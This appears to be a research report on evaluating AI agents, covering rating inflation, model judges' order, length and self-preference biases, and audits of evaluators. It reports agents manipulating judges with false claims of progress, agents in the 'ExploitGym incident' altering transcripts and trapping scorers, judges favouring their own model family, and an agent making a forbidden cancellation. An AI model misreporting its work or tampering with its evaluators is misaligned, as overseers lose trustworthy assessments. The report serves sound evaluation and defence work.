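In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (October 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues had agents write programs for 12 games and compared these programs with 1,920 archived ones by human contestants. In each run, an agent could play 128 test matches against opponents it chose and request up to 16 evaluations against the game's entire opponent pool. Each full evaluation gave it an Elo rating, and the highest rating from the run became its result. This rule resembles private testing on Chatbot Arena, where developers could publish the best of several variants. The researchers repeated each setting three times and reported the median.

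The size of this inflation depends on the random error in each rating, which the researchers don't report. A rough calculation, assuming one match against each of 200 opponents, gives a standard error of 25 Elo points if the matches are even and about 40 if the program wins nine in ten. If all 16 versions were equally good, the highest rating would be too high by about 45 to 70 points. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the versions differ in strength and some matches may depend little on chance.

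Luck can't explain most of the larger gains. On the game Dorado, GLM-5.3 went from 1,782 points at its second full evaluation to 2,210 at its sixteenth. Tripling the budget on four games gave the model 32 more chances at a lucky rating on each, but its best rating didn't change on two games and rose by 50 and 140 points on the others. This suggests that luck doesn't keep raising the results, though it is only weak evidence about how much luck inflated the first 16 ratings.

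First places are less reliable than large gains because a run stops as soon as its program ranks first, so one lucky evaluation is enough. If a program slightly weaker than the best human one had a 10% chance of ranking first in each evaluation, it would have an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 independent tries. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in six games, and evaluating each winning program once more would show how many rank first again.

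Differences between runs may matter more than the best-of-16 rule. GLM-5.3 reached 2,097 points on Pacman in one experiment and 2,704 in another with the same stated settings. On two other games, the results differed by about 30 points. A single run is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Re-scoring wouldn't show whether the programs were tailored to their opponents, because the agents practise against the same pool of opponents used to rate the programs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure performance against unseen opponents. The organisers could measure this by holding back some of the human programs for a final test. They still have a good reason to keep the detailed feedback, because GLM-5.3 did better on all three games tested when given full replays of its test matches instead of just whether it had won, with a gain of 526 points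 on Pacman. Some of that gain could be specific to the known opponents, which is another reason for the final test.

### Training for the expected test

Fresh tasks don't help if they are all of the kind entrants expected. If the hidden lists in the sorting contest always contain whole numbers, an entrant could write a program that sorts whole numbers very well and text badly, and it would keep scoring well on any number of new lists. The program may be a poor choice for people who need to sort names, even though it hasn't overfitted.

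*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang et al., 2026) analyses this as a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter, and a developer, who may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Drawing tasks at random and keeping them private forces the developer to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. When the developer's beliefs about those tasks match what society needs, the best way to score well is to build a broadly capable model.

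The advantage fades with each round of the contest, which reveals more about the evaluator's choice of tasks. After t rounds with k tasks each, Truong and colleagues bound the resulting loss by 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that matter and B is the largest possible difference in performance between two models on one task. With 400 such tasks and 20 revealed per round, the bound reaches a third of its maximum after ten rounds. Revealing five per round lowers that to a ninth but doubles the standard error of the scores.

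Their remedy is to keep correcting the mix of tasks, for example by adding kinds of work on which users report failures. They tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark, in which the evaluator at first knew about only four of eight skills. The loss kept growing without corrections, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks, but with corrections it peaked and then fell. These results support the mathematics, but the simulated developers behaved as the theory assumes, and real ones may not.

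Corrections also take work: HELM, a long-running collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues. They also note that private tests are harder for outsiders to check. An organiser can reduce that problem by announcing the full range of skills in advance, drawing the tasks in secret and publishing each batch once it is no longer in use. In the sorting contest, entrants would know that the lists might contain numbers, names or dates and might already be nearly in order, but they would not know which kinds of list would decide the result.

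## Using language models as judges without favouritism or manipulation

A program can check whether a list is in order, but not whether the code that sorted it is easy to follow. Suppose the organiser of the sorting contest awards up to seven extra points for clear code and a good written explanation. If hundreds of entries arrive, nobody will have time to read them all, so the organiser uses a model judge, which is a language model that scores agents' work or picks the better of two entries. Contests in customer service, web browsing or report writing often depend on such judges for the whole score.

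Model judges can favour some entrants over others of equal merit, usually without anyone intending it. Entrants can also write things that persuade a judge to pass work that should fail.

### Order, length and style

Some judges tend to prefer whichever answer they read first. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

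Gemma changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, which is more than random indecision can explain. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, regardless of order, the chance that it picks different answers in two tries is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability q would change its verdict on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, which matches Gemma's rate when q = 0.88. The models tested date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but an organiser can easily check a judge by swapping the order and counting how often the verdict changes.

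The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ. This removes the advantage of going first, but it doubles the number of judgements and loses information, since nearly four-fifths of Gemma's verdicts would become ties. It can also hide other biases, because they can't show up in pairs that always end in a tie. When judges rank a long list, the organiser can shuffle it separately for each judge and task.

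Language models used as judges also tend to rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work, and the same models then ranked the answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. Some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank, since completeness was one of the criteria. But the researchers also cite an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores when paired with unrelated questions. A length limit that every entrant knows in advance is probably fairer than a correction afterwards, because a correction based on length alone treats padding and thoroughness alike.

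Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. The words in answers from a judge's own family were about twice as probable, on average, as those in other answers. When the researchers adjusted for this in a statistical model, the judges' estimated preference for their own family fell by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing. If it does, that would explain why removing names from entries isn't enough. The judges in the medical study favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden, and did so slightly less when the researchers revealed them.

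### Telling favouritism from a fair result

Suppose judge X gives agents from its own model family an average of 5.8 points out of 7, and gives all other agents 5.0. The gap could be favouritism, or the agents from X's family could be better. To find out, the organiser has judge Y, from another family, score the same work.

| | X's family | Other agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
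| Judge Y | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 |

Judge Y also prefers X's family, but by less. Subtracting one difference from the other gives

(5.8 − 5.0) − (5.2 − 4.9) = 0.5

so X favours its own family by an estimated 0.5 points relative to Y. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Both judges scored the same work, so its quality cancels out. General strictness cancels out as well, since the answer would still be 0.5 if X added a point to every score.

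Because the 0.5 is measured relative to Y, part of it may reflect Y's bias rather than X's. Y may underrate X's family or, if the other agents include Y's own relatives, favour them. The organiser can leave Y's relatives out of the calculation or add a third judge. The comparison also works only if both judges spread their scores equally widely. If X's scores were twice as spread out as Y's, Y's gap of 0.3 would become 0.6 on X's scale without any favouritism. Putting both sets of scores on a common scale first avoids this problem.

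Data from Awuni and colleagues show that the raw gap between a judge's support for its own model family and its support for others can be misleading. The researchers first calculated this gap for each judge, measuring support as the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, counting ties as half. Qwen's judge looked strongly biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points, while Yi's looked neutral, at −0.4. But the gaps closely followed the quality of the families' answers (the correlation was 0.95), which was highest for Qwen and lowest for Yi.

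The researchers then kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Yi's answers won 42.1% of comparisons when the other three models judged and 49.7% when Yi judged, a difference of 7.6 points. Qwen's answers won 54.4% when the other models judged and 62.0% when Qwen judged, also a 7.6-point difference. The two judges therefore favoured their own answers equally, although one had looked neutral. This comparison needs no correction for strictness because every judge awards the same number of wins.

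### How much judges favour their own

Across the four families, the average preference for answers from a related model was 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. No judge was given its own answers. The average was 6.6 points in a repeat test with smaller judges at higher numerical precision, and the effect didn't shrink after adjusting for human verdicts on some of the pairs. However, people found quality hard to judge, and two trained annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. The prompts were open-ended and in English, so the result may not hold for code or mathematics.

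The medical study used much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each judge received all eight answers to a question in random order and without names, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and ranked them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the judge and on how the researchers measured it. These are four of the eight:

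| Judge | Places higher than other judges put its answers | Its score for its answers minus other judges' score | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

The last column is a misleading measure of bias. It makes Opus look the most biased and Qwen hardly biased at all, but the other judges also liked Opus's answers best and put Qwen's near the bottom. The scores mislead in a different way. Terra scored its own answers three-quarters of a point lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above nearly all their rivals. Terra probably marks everyone's work strictly, and a difference-in-differences calculation would have corrected for that.

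Ansari and colleagues compare ranks as their main measure because this avoids both problems, but no answer can rank higher than first. From the published figures, the other judges appear to have ranked Opus's answers about second on average, so Opus could move them up by only about one place, which it did. Sol had more room, and ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

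The preference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the same models judged simulated consultations with patients. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers when the study came out, so it doesn't show which judges were most accurate.

Other evidence suggests that some judges disfavour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. A choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, but when neither answer was its own, it chose a designated one in 43.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, so it seemed to mark itself down. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear preference.

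Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, mildly favoured its own answers in the medical study. The model, the task and the method all differed, so an organiser shouldn't assume that a judge's bias in one contest will carry over to the next. A judge's skill doesn't predict its bias either. Of the 13 models that could spot a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four disfavoured themselves by more than 8. A weakness of this study is that the two models that decided which answers were equally good may have been biased too.

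### When favouritism changes the ranking

Favouritism reverses the order of two agents when the judge favours the worse one by more than the real gap between them. If a judge adds half a point to its relatives' scores, a relative that is 0.3 points worse than an unrelated rival will come out ahead by 0.2, but one that is a full point worse will still lose. If all the entrants are relatives of the judge and it favours them equally, as can happen in an evolutionary search that uses a single model, their order doesn't change. The search can still drift towards whatever style the judge likes.

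In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) measured both favouritism and ranking. Twenty-five agents, built on models from six companies, dealt with simulated retail and airline customers in about 3,700 conversations. Four model judges scored the conversations out of 7. Separate checks, mostly automatic, showed whether each agent had done what the task required, for example by inspecting the customer database. In a difference-in-differences analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points compared with GPT-5.5 as a judge. Even so, the two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order.

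The ranking held because the agents' average scores varied widely, from 1.9 to 5.6, so a shift of 0.75 wasn't enough to reverse the order of most pairs. A shift that size could still move an agent over a fixed pass mark, and Bodhwani and colleagues advise checking such thresholds with a judge from another model family.

Two rankings can also correlate highly while placing individual agents very differently. GPT-5.5 ranked one version of the Qwen3-235B agent fourth, above all six Claude agents, whereas Opus 4.8 ranked it twelfth, below all six. That agent completed 59% of its tasks. The Claude agent with the best record completed 87%, but GPT-5.5 ranked it ninth. A company choosing between these two agents would pick a different one depending on which judge's ranking it followed.

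Opus 4.8, the judge that seemed to favour Claude agents, was more accurate here than GPT-5.5. It ranked each of the six Claude agents closer to the agent's rank by completed tasks than GPT-5.5 did. Part of the 0.75 may therefore come from GPT-5.5 underrating Claude agents. A set of tasks with independent evidence of success can show which judge is at fault, which difference-in-differences can't do.

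Favouritism can more easily change the result of a close contest. The average preference that Awuni and colleagues found is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in a top ten from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses a model judge, although the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth when all eight judges counted. By a rough calculation from the published figures, leaving out each judge's ranking of its own answers reverses their order but keeps the top three in the same places.

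A judge that ranks a rival first may still favour its own answers. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge how well seven models handled complaints. GPT-5 gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro an average of about 3.65 out of 5 and itself about 3.58. It may still have overrated its own answers, in which case DeepSeek's true lead is larger. The researchers sensibly checked the ranking with three judges from other model families, but all four judges were also entrants, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only entrant with no judge from its own family.

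### Persuading a judge to pass failed work

Early attacks on model judges were crude. *Gaming the Judge*, a paper from January 2026, cites some that used a single trigger word and others that used a stock phrase such as "all instructions are followed". In the sorting contest, an entrant could try the same thing by claiming at the end of its explanation that independent reviewers had found the code exceptionally clear.

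*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests a less obvious influence on verdicts, the wording of an agent's reasoning. Judges of web agents often read this reasoning alongside the agent's actions and screenshots of the pages it visited. The researchers had a language model rewrite only the reasoning in 800 records of such runs. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so any change in the verdict must have come from the new wording or from chance.

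In one run, an agent had to book a hotel from 30 March but clicked on 31 March, and the judge failed the run for the wrong date. The agent's reasoning was then rewritten to include statements that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed the date. The judge passed this version, although the click on 31 March was still in the record.

The paper's headline figure, a rise in false passes of up to 90%, is a relative increase. Organisers need the absolute numbers, because relative figures can make a fairly robust judge look worse than a weak one. When the reasoning included false claims of progress, GPT-4o's false-pass rate rose by 94%, or 27.3 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 29% of failed runs to about 56%. Blaming the website for problems raised o4-mini's rate by 117%, but that was only 7.5 points, from roughly 6% to 14%.

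Inventing progress was the most effective method on average. A confident tone alone added 5 to 10 points, and careful-sounding reasoning had less effect. A judge's performance on the original records didn't predict how easily the rewritten ones would fool it.

In a smaller experiment, two live agents built on the same model attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other was told to sound confident and play problems down. The agents succeeded about equally often, but the two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

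The judges in these tests are all older models, and current ones may be harder to fool. The experiments also don't show how often agents write misleading reasoning without being told to. But agents in the ExploitGym incident expected a scorer to read their transcripts and looked for ways to alter those transcripts, so the risk is real. In an evolutionary search, a habit of describing work too favourably could also spread without any agent intending to mislead.

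### What better instructions can do

Changing only the prompt can reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This cut the bias of four strongly biased judges by 31.5% on average, though a 69.9% drop for LongCat-Flash-Chat raised the average. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict didn't reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

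Listing criteria alone may not be enough. In the medical study, judges favoured their own answers by 1.26 places without criteria and by 1.22 places with them. The benefit may come from forcing judges to make a choice on each criterion, which makes it harder for one general impression to decide the whole judgement, but nobody has tested this on the medical answers.

The simplest defence against manipulation is to tell the judge not to trust the agent's account and to rely on its actions and the screenshots. In *Gaming the Judge*, manipulation raised GPT-4o's false-pass rate by 27 points without such a warning and by 18 with it. The warning cut the rise from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. In a separate test without the warning, taking the majority verdict from many runs of the same judge lowered the rise by 8 to 12 points for two judges,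 but their false-pass rates remained high.

Hiding the reasoning removes this way of misleading the judge, but it also makes the actions harder to interpret, and most of the judges tested then wrongly failed more successful runs. For o4-mini, the share of successful runs it recognised fell by more than 13 points. Strong warnings had a similar drawback. The researchers suspect that these measures mostly make judges stricter rather than better at telling real progress from false claims. A stricter judge may still be the right choice where false passes do more harm than false failures, but it could be unfair to agents whose honest work is hard to follow without an explanation.

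An organiser should also treat everything an agent submits as data, by putting it in a clearly marked part of the prompt, making sure the agent can't imitate the closing mark, and telling the judge to ignore any instructions inside. The earlier audit of agent benchmarks found that WebArena didn't do this. Marking the text helps against an instruction such as "award full marks", but not against the hotel example, which contained a false statement and no instruction.

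### Why more judges may add little

A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose there are m judges, each with random errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/m)

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and four judges cut the variance to a quarter. If r is 0.6, four judges cut it only to 70%, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A hundred judges would still leave 60%. Awuni and colleagues cite Kohli's *Nine judges, two effective votes* (2026). By this formula, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones when r is about 0.44.

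Averaging the judges' scores doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If every judge adds half a point for a long explanation, the average also rises by half a point.

Bodhwani and colleagues found that a panel of judges can add little when agents are nearly equal. In 87 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, their main judge, Opus 4.8, ranked the less successful agent higher 27 times (31%). Averaging all four judges also produced 27 errors. For pairs further apart, Opus 4.8 was wrong less than 1% of the time.

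The researchers blame errors that the judges shared. These probably explain much of the result, since the judges' scores were highly correlated, but they may not explain all of it. The success rates used to check the judges had standard errors of 3 to 6 points, so in some close pairs the agent with the lower measured rate may have been the better one. No panel of judges can correct mistakes in those rates. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close did help. The error rate fell to about 15% on the remaining pairs, which made up between a third and a half of the total.

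Panels are more useful against favouritism, provided the organiser chooses the members carefully. Suppose four companies each have one entrant and one judge, and each judge adds 0.4 points to its own company's entrant. Each entrant's average score rises by 0.1, so the order among the four doesn't change. But a startup with no judge on the panel gains nothing and could lose to an equally good rival. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a panel with one judge from the same model family as one of the two candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

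Leaving out related judges is better when enough others are available. For head-to-head comparisons, the organiser can use only judges that are related to neither entrant. With numerical scores, this can be unfair because entrants then have different judges, and some judges are stricter than others. To correct for this, the organiser can first have all the judges score the same set of work, then adjust for differences in strictness. Related models can also be hard to identify, since one company may have trained its model on text written by another company's model.

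### Judges that check the evidence

A judge that only reads what it is given can miss facts that decide the case. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the record may not show the final state of a file, database or web page, and that the judge may not know whether an outside claim, such as a recommended dose, is true. The survey's remedy is to make the judge an agent too, so that it can open the file or look up the dose. A group of models that only repeat the same overall judgment and vote doesn't meet the survey's definition of an agent judge, which requires at least one step to find evidence, check a specific point or build on another check.

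In GAUGE, some judges saw only the conversation and rated how satisfied the customer would be. Their scores were no better than chance at separating successful conversations from failed ones. Other judges also saw the task and the agent's actions, and were told to consider whether the agent had solved the problem. They scored a successful conversation above a failed one about 73% of the time. Because the instructions also differed, the extra evidence may not account for the whole improvement. People without that evidence did no better than the first group of judges. Of the conversations that three human raters found satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample.

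In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving tools to the same models. Their benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 records of agents' work on web searches, files, databases and office documents. For all but the web searches, they replayed each agent's actions to recreate the final state for a judge to inspect. They measured the judges' accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of passed work that is correct with the share of correct work that passes.

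| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Tools raised the scores of both models tested with them by about 13 points, but Gemini without tools still beat GPT-5 mini with tools. The benefit varied by task. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations, where it could open the slides and look at them, but less than 2 on one set of database tasks. Letting a judge take more steps helped, but giving it more time to reason didn't always help.

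Even the best of these results includes many errors. If half the work in a test is correct, a judge that passes everything gets an F1 score of 67. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared several tool-using judges on preference tests. An organiser should therefore measure a judge's error rates on cases with known answers before relying on it, whatever tools it has.

AJ-Bench used ordinary records, so it doesn't show how well tool-using judges resist manipulation. In principle they should do better, because a judge that opens the hotel booking will see 31 March whatever the agent wrote about it. But this works only if the agent couldn't have altered the evidence, so a log written by the agent is just another claim.

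Tools also give entrants more ways to interfere. A submitted file can contain instructions for the judge, and a submitted program can do harm when the judge runs it. In the ExploitGym incident, agents set traps meant to send back information about the scorer. Shi and colleagues give each judge a separate copy of the restored environment. For a competition, the copy should also be disposable, with no access to other entries or stored scores, and no internet connection unless the task needs one.

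Limiting what the judge decides also helps. In the sorting contest, the verifier should still check whether the lists are in order, and the timer should still measure how fast the program runs. The judge could run the program on a few small lists to see whether the written explanation is true, and then award only the seven points for clarity.

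## Testing the evaluator against cases with known answers

An organiser can measure how often an evaluator makes mistakes by giving it work whose correct result somebody already knows. Laboratories check blood tests in much the same way, on samples from people who certainly have a disease and people who certainly don't. The method suits verifiers and model judges alike, and a full audit has six steps:

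1. Read each task alongside its reference solution and scoring code, and look for contradictions.
2. Build an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases with trusted labels. It should contain correct work, wrong work and work that deliberately games the evaluator.
3. Enter agents that do nothing or answer at random.
4. Alter some cases in ways that shouldn't change the score, and others in ways that should.
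5. Score everything at least twice.
6. Compare the evaluator's error rates for different kinds of agent.

In the sorting contest, the second, third and fourth steps might produce entries like these:

| Entry | Correct result | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The reference program | Pass | The task or the verifier is broken |
| A correct program with an unusual method | Pass | The verifier is too strict |
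| A program that prints an empty list | Fail | The verifier checks only the order |
| A program that drops repeated numbers | Fail | The verifier doesn't compare output with input |
| A program with stored answers | Fail | Entrants can predict or find the test lists |
| The reference program with its variables renamed | Same speed score | Something other than speed affects the score |
| The reference program with an added delay | Lower speed score | The timer misses some of the work |

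The examples of incorrect work should include real failures by recent agents as well as programs that someone broke on purpose. Deliberate mistakes tend to be obvious, so an evaluator tested only on those will look stricter than it is. The examples of gaming can come from the earlier search for exploits.

The set also needs more cases than one might expect. An evaluator that rejects all 11 gamed entries in a set could still have a false-pass rate as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 gamed entries with no false passes, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300.

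### Agents that do nothing and changes to the work

An agent that returned nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traced the 38% to tasks in which the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome in these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. An agent that printed the whole database would pass another 2% of the airline tasks, because the scorer for those tasks only checks that the reply contains the right words.

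An idle agent can score above zero even when the scorer is right, as it did here, because refusing was the correct response in some tasks. But since an agent can get 38 points by doing nothing, the first 38 points of any agent's score aren't evidence of skill. Organisers can publish the idle agent's score next to everyone else's, or give credit for a refusal only if the agent has looked up the relevant rule. For tasks with a few possible answers, a random guesser provides the same kind of baseline.

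Making small changes to a submission shows what an evaluator responds to. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites, and one of its checks looked for the command SLEEP in a database log. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even where it would never run. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points until Zhu and colleagues fixed it. A test case with the word in a harmless place would have exposed it. In KernelBench, the verifier varied the input values but not the array shapes or memory layouts, which overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

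The reference solution also needs rerunning from time to time. Changes to websites after the release of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computing, broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. This made the best open agent's score there 28 points too low.

Some evaluators run without errors but measure nothing. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had AI coding assistants write evaluators for 20 agents. They counted an evaluator as a failure if it gave constant or all-zero scores, or if it treated the agent's own prediction as the correct answer. Even with special instructions, the assistants produced a usable evaluator on the first attempt only 65% of the time. Testing with one deliberately spoiled entry is enough to catch an evaluator whose score never changes.

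### Checking the tasks with a checklist or a model

Zhu and colleagues collected checks like these in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has three parts:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** a positive result means that the agent really succeeded.
- **Reporting:** the developers disclose known flaws, estimate their effect, and give margins of error and baselines.

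Many items on Zhu and colleagues' list are practical, such as clearing all data between tasks, providing a program that solves each task automatically, or checking trial runs for odd results. If agents fail only the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Developers still use the list. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, goes through the list's three parts and names the lack of a human baseline as its own main gap.

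People who write a task often can't see what they left out of it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings and asks it to find contradictions between them. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine experts had helped check, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers confirmed. In one task, the instructions asked for drugs in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the scoring script looked for their ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

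BenchGuard found the 12 defects itself, so they don't show how many others it missed. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 separate issues. Five models together exactly matched 20 of them (83.3%), and the best single model matched 13. The audit of all 50 tasks cost $14.38.

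It also produced 383 findings that someone has to read, many of them duplicates or trivial. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort through the findings that matched no expert revision, and identified five clusters of likely new problems. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the expert reviewers had missed it.

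Reading a task's files won't reveal every fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that scores also depend on the tools an agent uses. If a tool reports that it has cancelled a booking but leaves the database unchanged, an honest agent can fail. The organiser can test for this by making a change with each tool and reading the result back.

### Sensitivity, specificity and agreement

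Once the anchor set has trusted labels, a few standard measures describe the evaluator's mistakes:

- **Sensitivity (Se)** is the share of correct work that passes, so the false-fail rate is 1 − Se.
- **Specificity (Sp)** is the share of wrong work that fails, so the false-pass rate is 1 − Sp.
- **Chance-corrected agreement** measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what luck would produce. Cohen's kappa, the usual version, is (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).
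- **Test-retest reliability** is how consistently the evaluator scores the same work on two occasions, for example the share of verdicts that stay the same.

Raw agreement can be misleading if most of the work is correct. With 90 correct cases and 10 wrong ones, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Its sensitivity is 100%, but its specificity is 0, and its kappa is also 0 because chance alone would give 90% agreement.

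Reliability can mislead too. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared evaluators on 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, a later version of tau-bench. A GPT-4.1 mini judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%. To find out which was right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. The sensitivity and specificity in this table follow from Im's error rates for whether the agent handled the request correctly:

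| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forbidden changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 80% | 84% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 97% | 8% | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the company's policy | 62% | 100% | 12% | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 77% | 70% | 5 of 11 |
| A simple rule with no model | 77% | 97% | 50% | 11 of 11 |

The last column counts forbidden changes, where the agent altered the database although company policy required it to refuse. In one, an airline agent cancelled a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. The simple rule checks only whether the task called for a change and whether one happened, so it catches every forbidden change but usually misses changes with the wrong content. It also requires someone to record in advance which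 requests call for a change.

The smaller judge agreed with people only slightly more often than a judge that passed everything, which would have agreed 57% of the time. Once GPT-5.6 Sol was given the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. An organiser who tested it only on gamed work would have seen no errors. With only 120 labelled conversations, the margins of error are wide, and Im found no significant difference between Sol without the policy and the simple rule.

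### Errors in the human labels

The two people in Im's study disagreed on at least one label in 62 of the 120 conversations. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (kappa 0.69), but at first only 65% of the time on whether it had followed the policy. They then met, settled on a narrower definition and judged again separately. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31 because both now answered "compliant" so often that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement.

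Im's procedure for handling disagreements between labellers is worth copying. The two labellers resolved each dispute in writing, kept the original labels, and repeated the comparison using only the labels they had agreed on from the start. The main results for correct handling and for forbidden changes held up. The order of the evaluators on policy compliance changed, and always answering "compliant" agreed with the labels at least as well as any of the four main evaluators did, so Im declined to rank them on policy compliance. The labellers were Im and a colleague, and people from outside would have been more independent.

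Even a low rate of random label errors badly distorts measured specificity when wrong work is rare. Suppose 10% of the anchors are wrong and people mislabel 5% of the anchors. About a third of the anchors labelled "wrong" will then be correct work, so a perfect evaluator would appear to have a specificity of only 68%. Including roughly equal numbers of correct and wrong anchors reduces the distortion.

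Errors that the labels and the evaluator share have the opposite effect. If a labeller and the evaluator both believe an agent's confident but false account of a booking, the evaluator will look more accurate than it is. Labellers should therefore see the final state of the files or database, and they shouldn't know which agent did the work. They also need more options than pass and fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, separates real failures from evaluator errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to decide.

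### How high agreement can hide a reversed ranking

Suppose agent A truly succeeds on 60% of tasks and agent B on 50%. The evaluator passes 90% of correct work from either agent. It fails 95% of A's wrong work but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's failures look more convincing. If θ is an agent's true success rate, the share of its work that passes is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Agent A scores 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 56% and agent B scores 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 60%, so the worse agent wins.

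The evaluator is right about 92% of A's work and 80% of B's, or 86% overall. Many organisers would accept that figure, but they couldn't tell from it that the evaluator ranks the two agents in the wrong order. An agent as good as B whose failures looked like A's would have scored 47.5%, so B gains an unfair 12.5 points from how its failures look.

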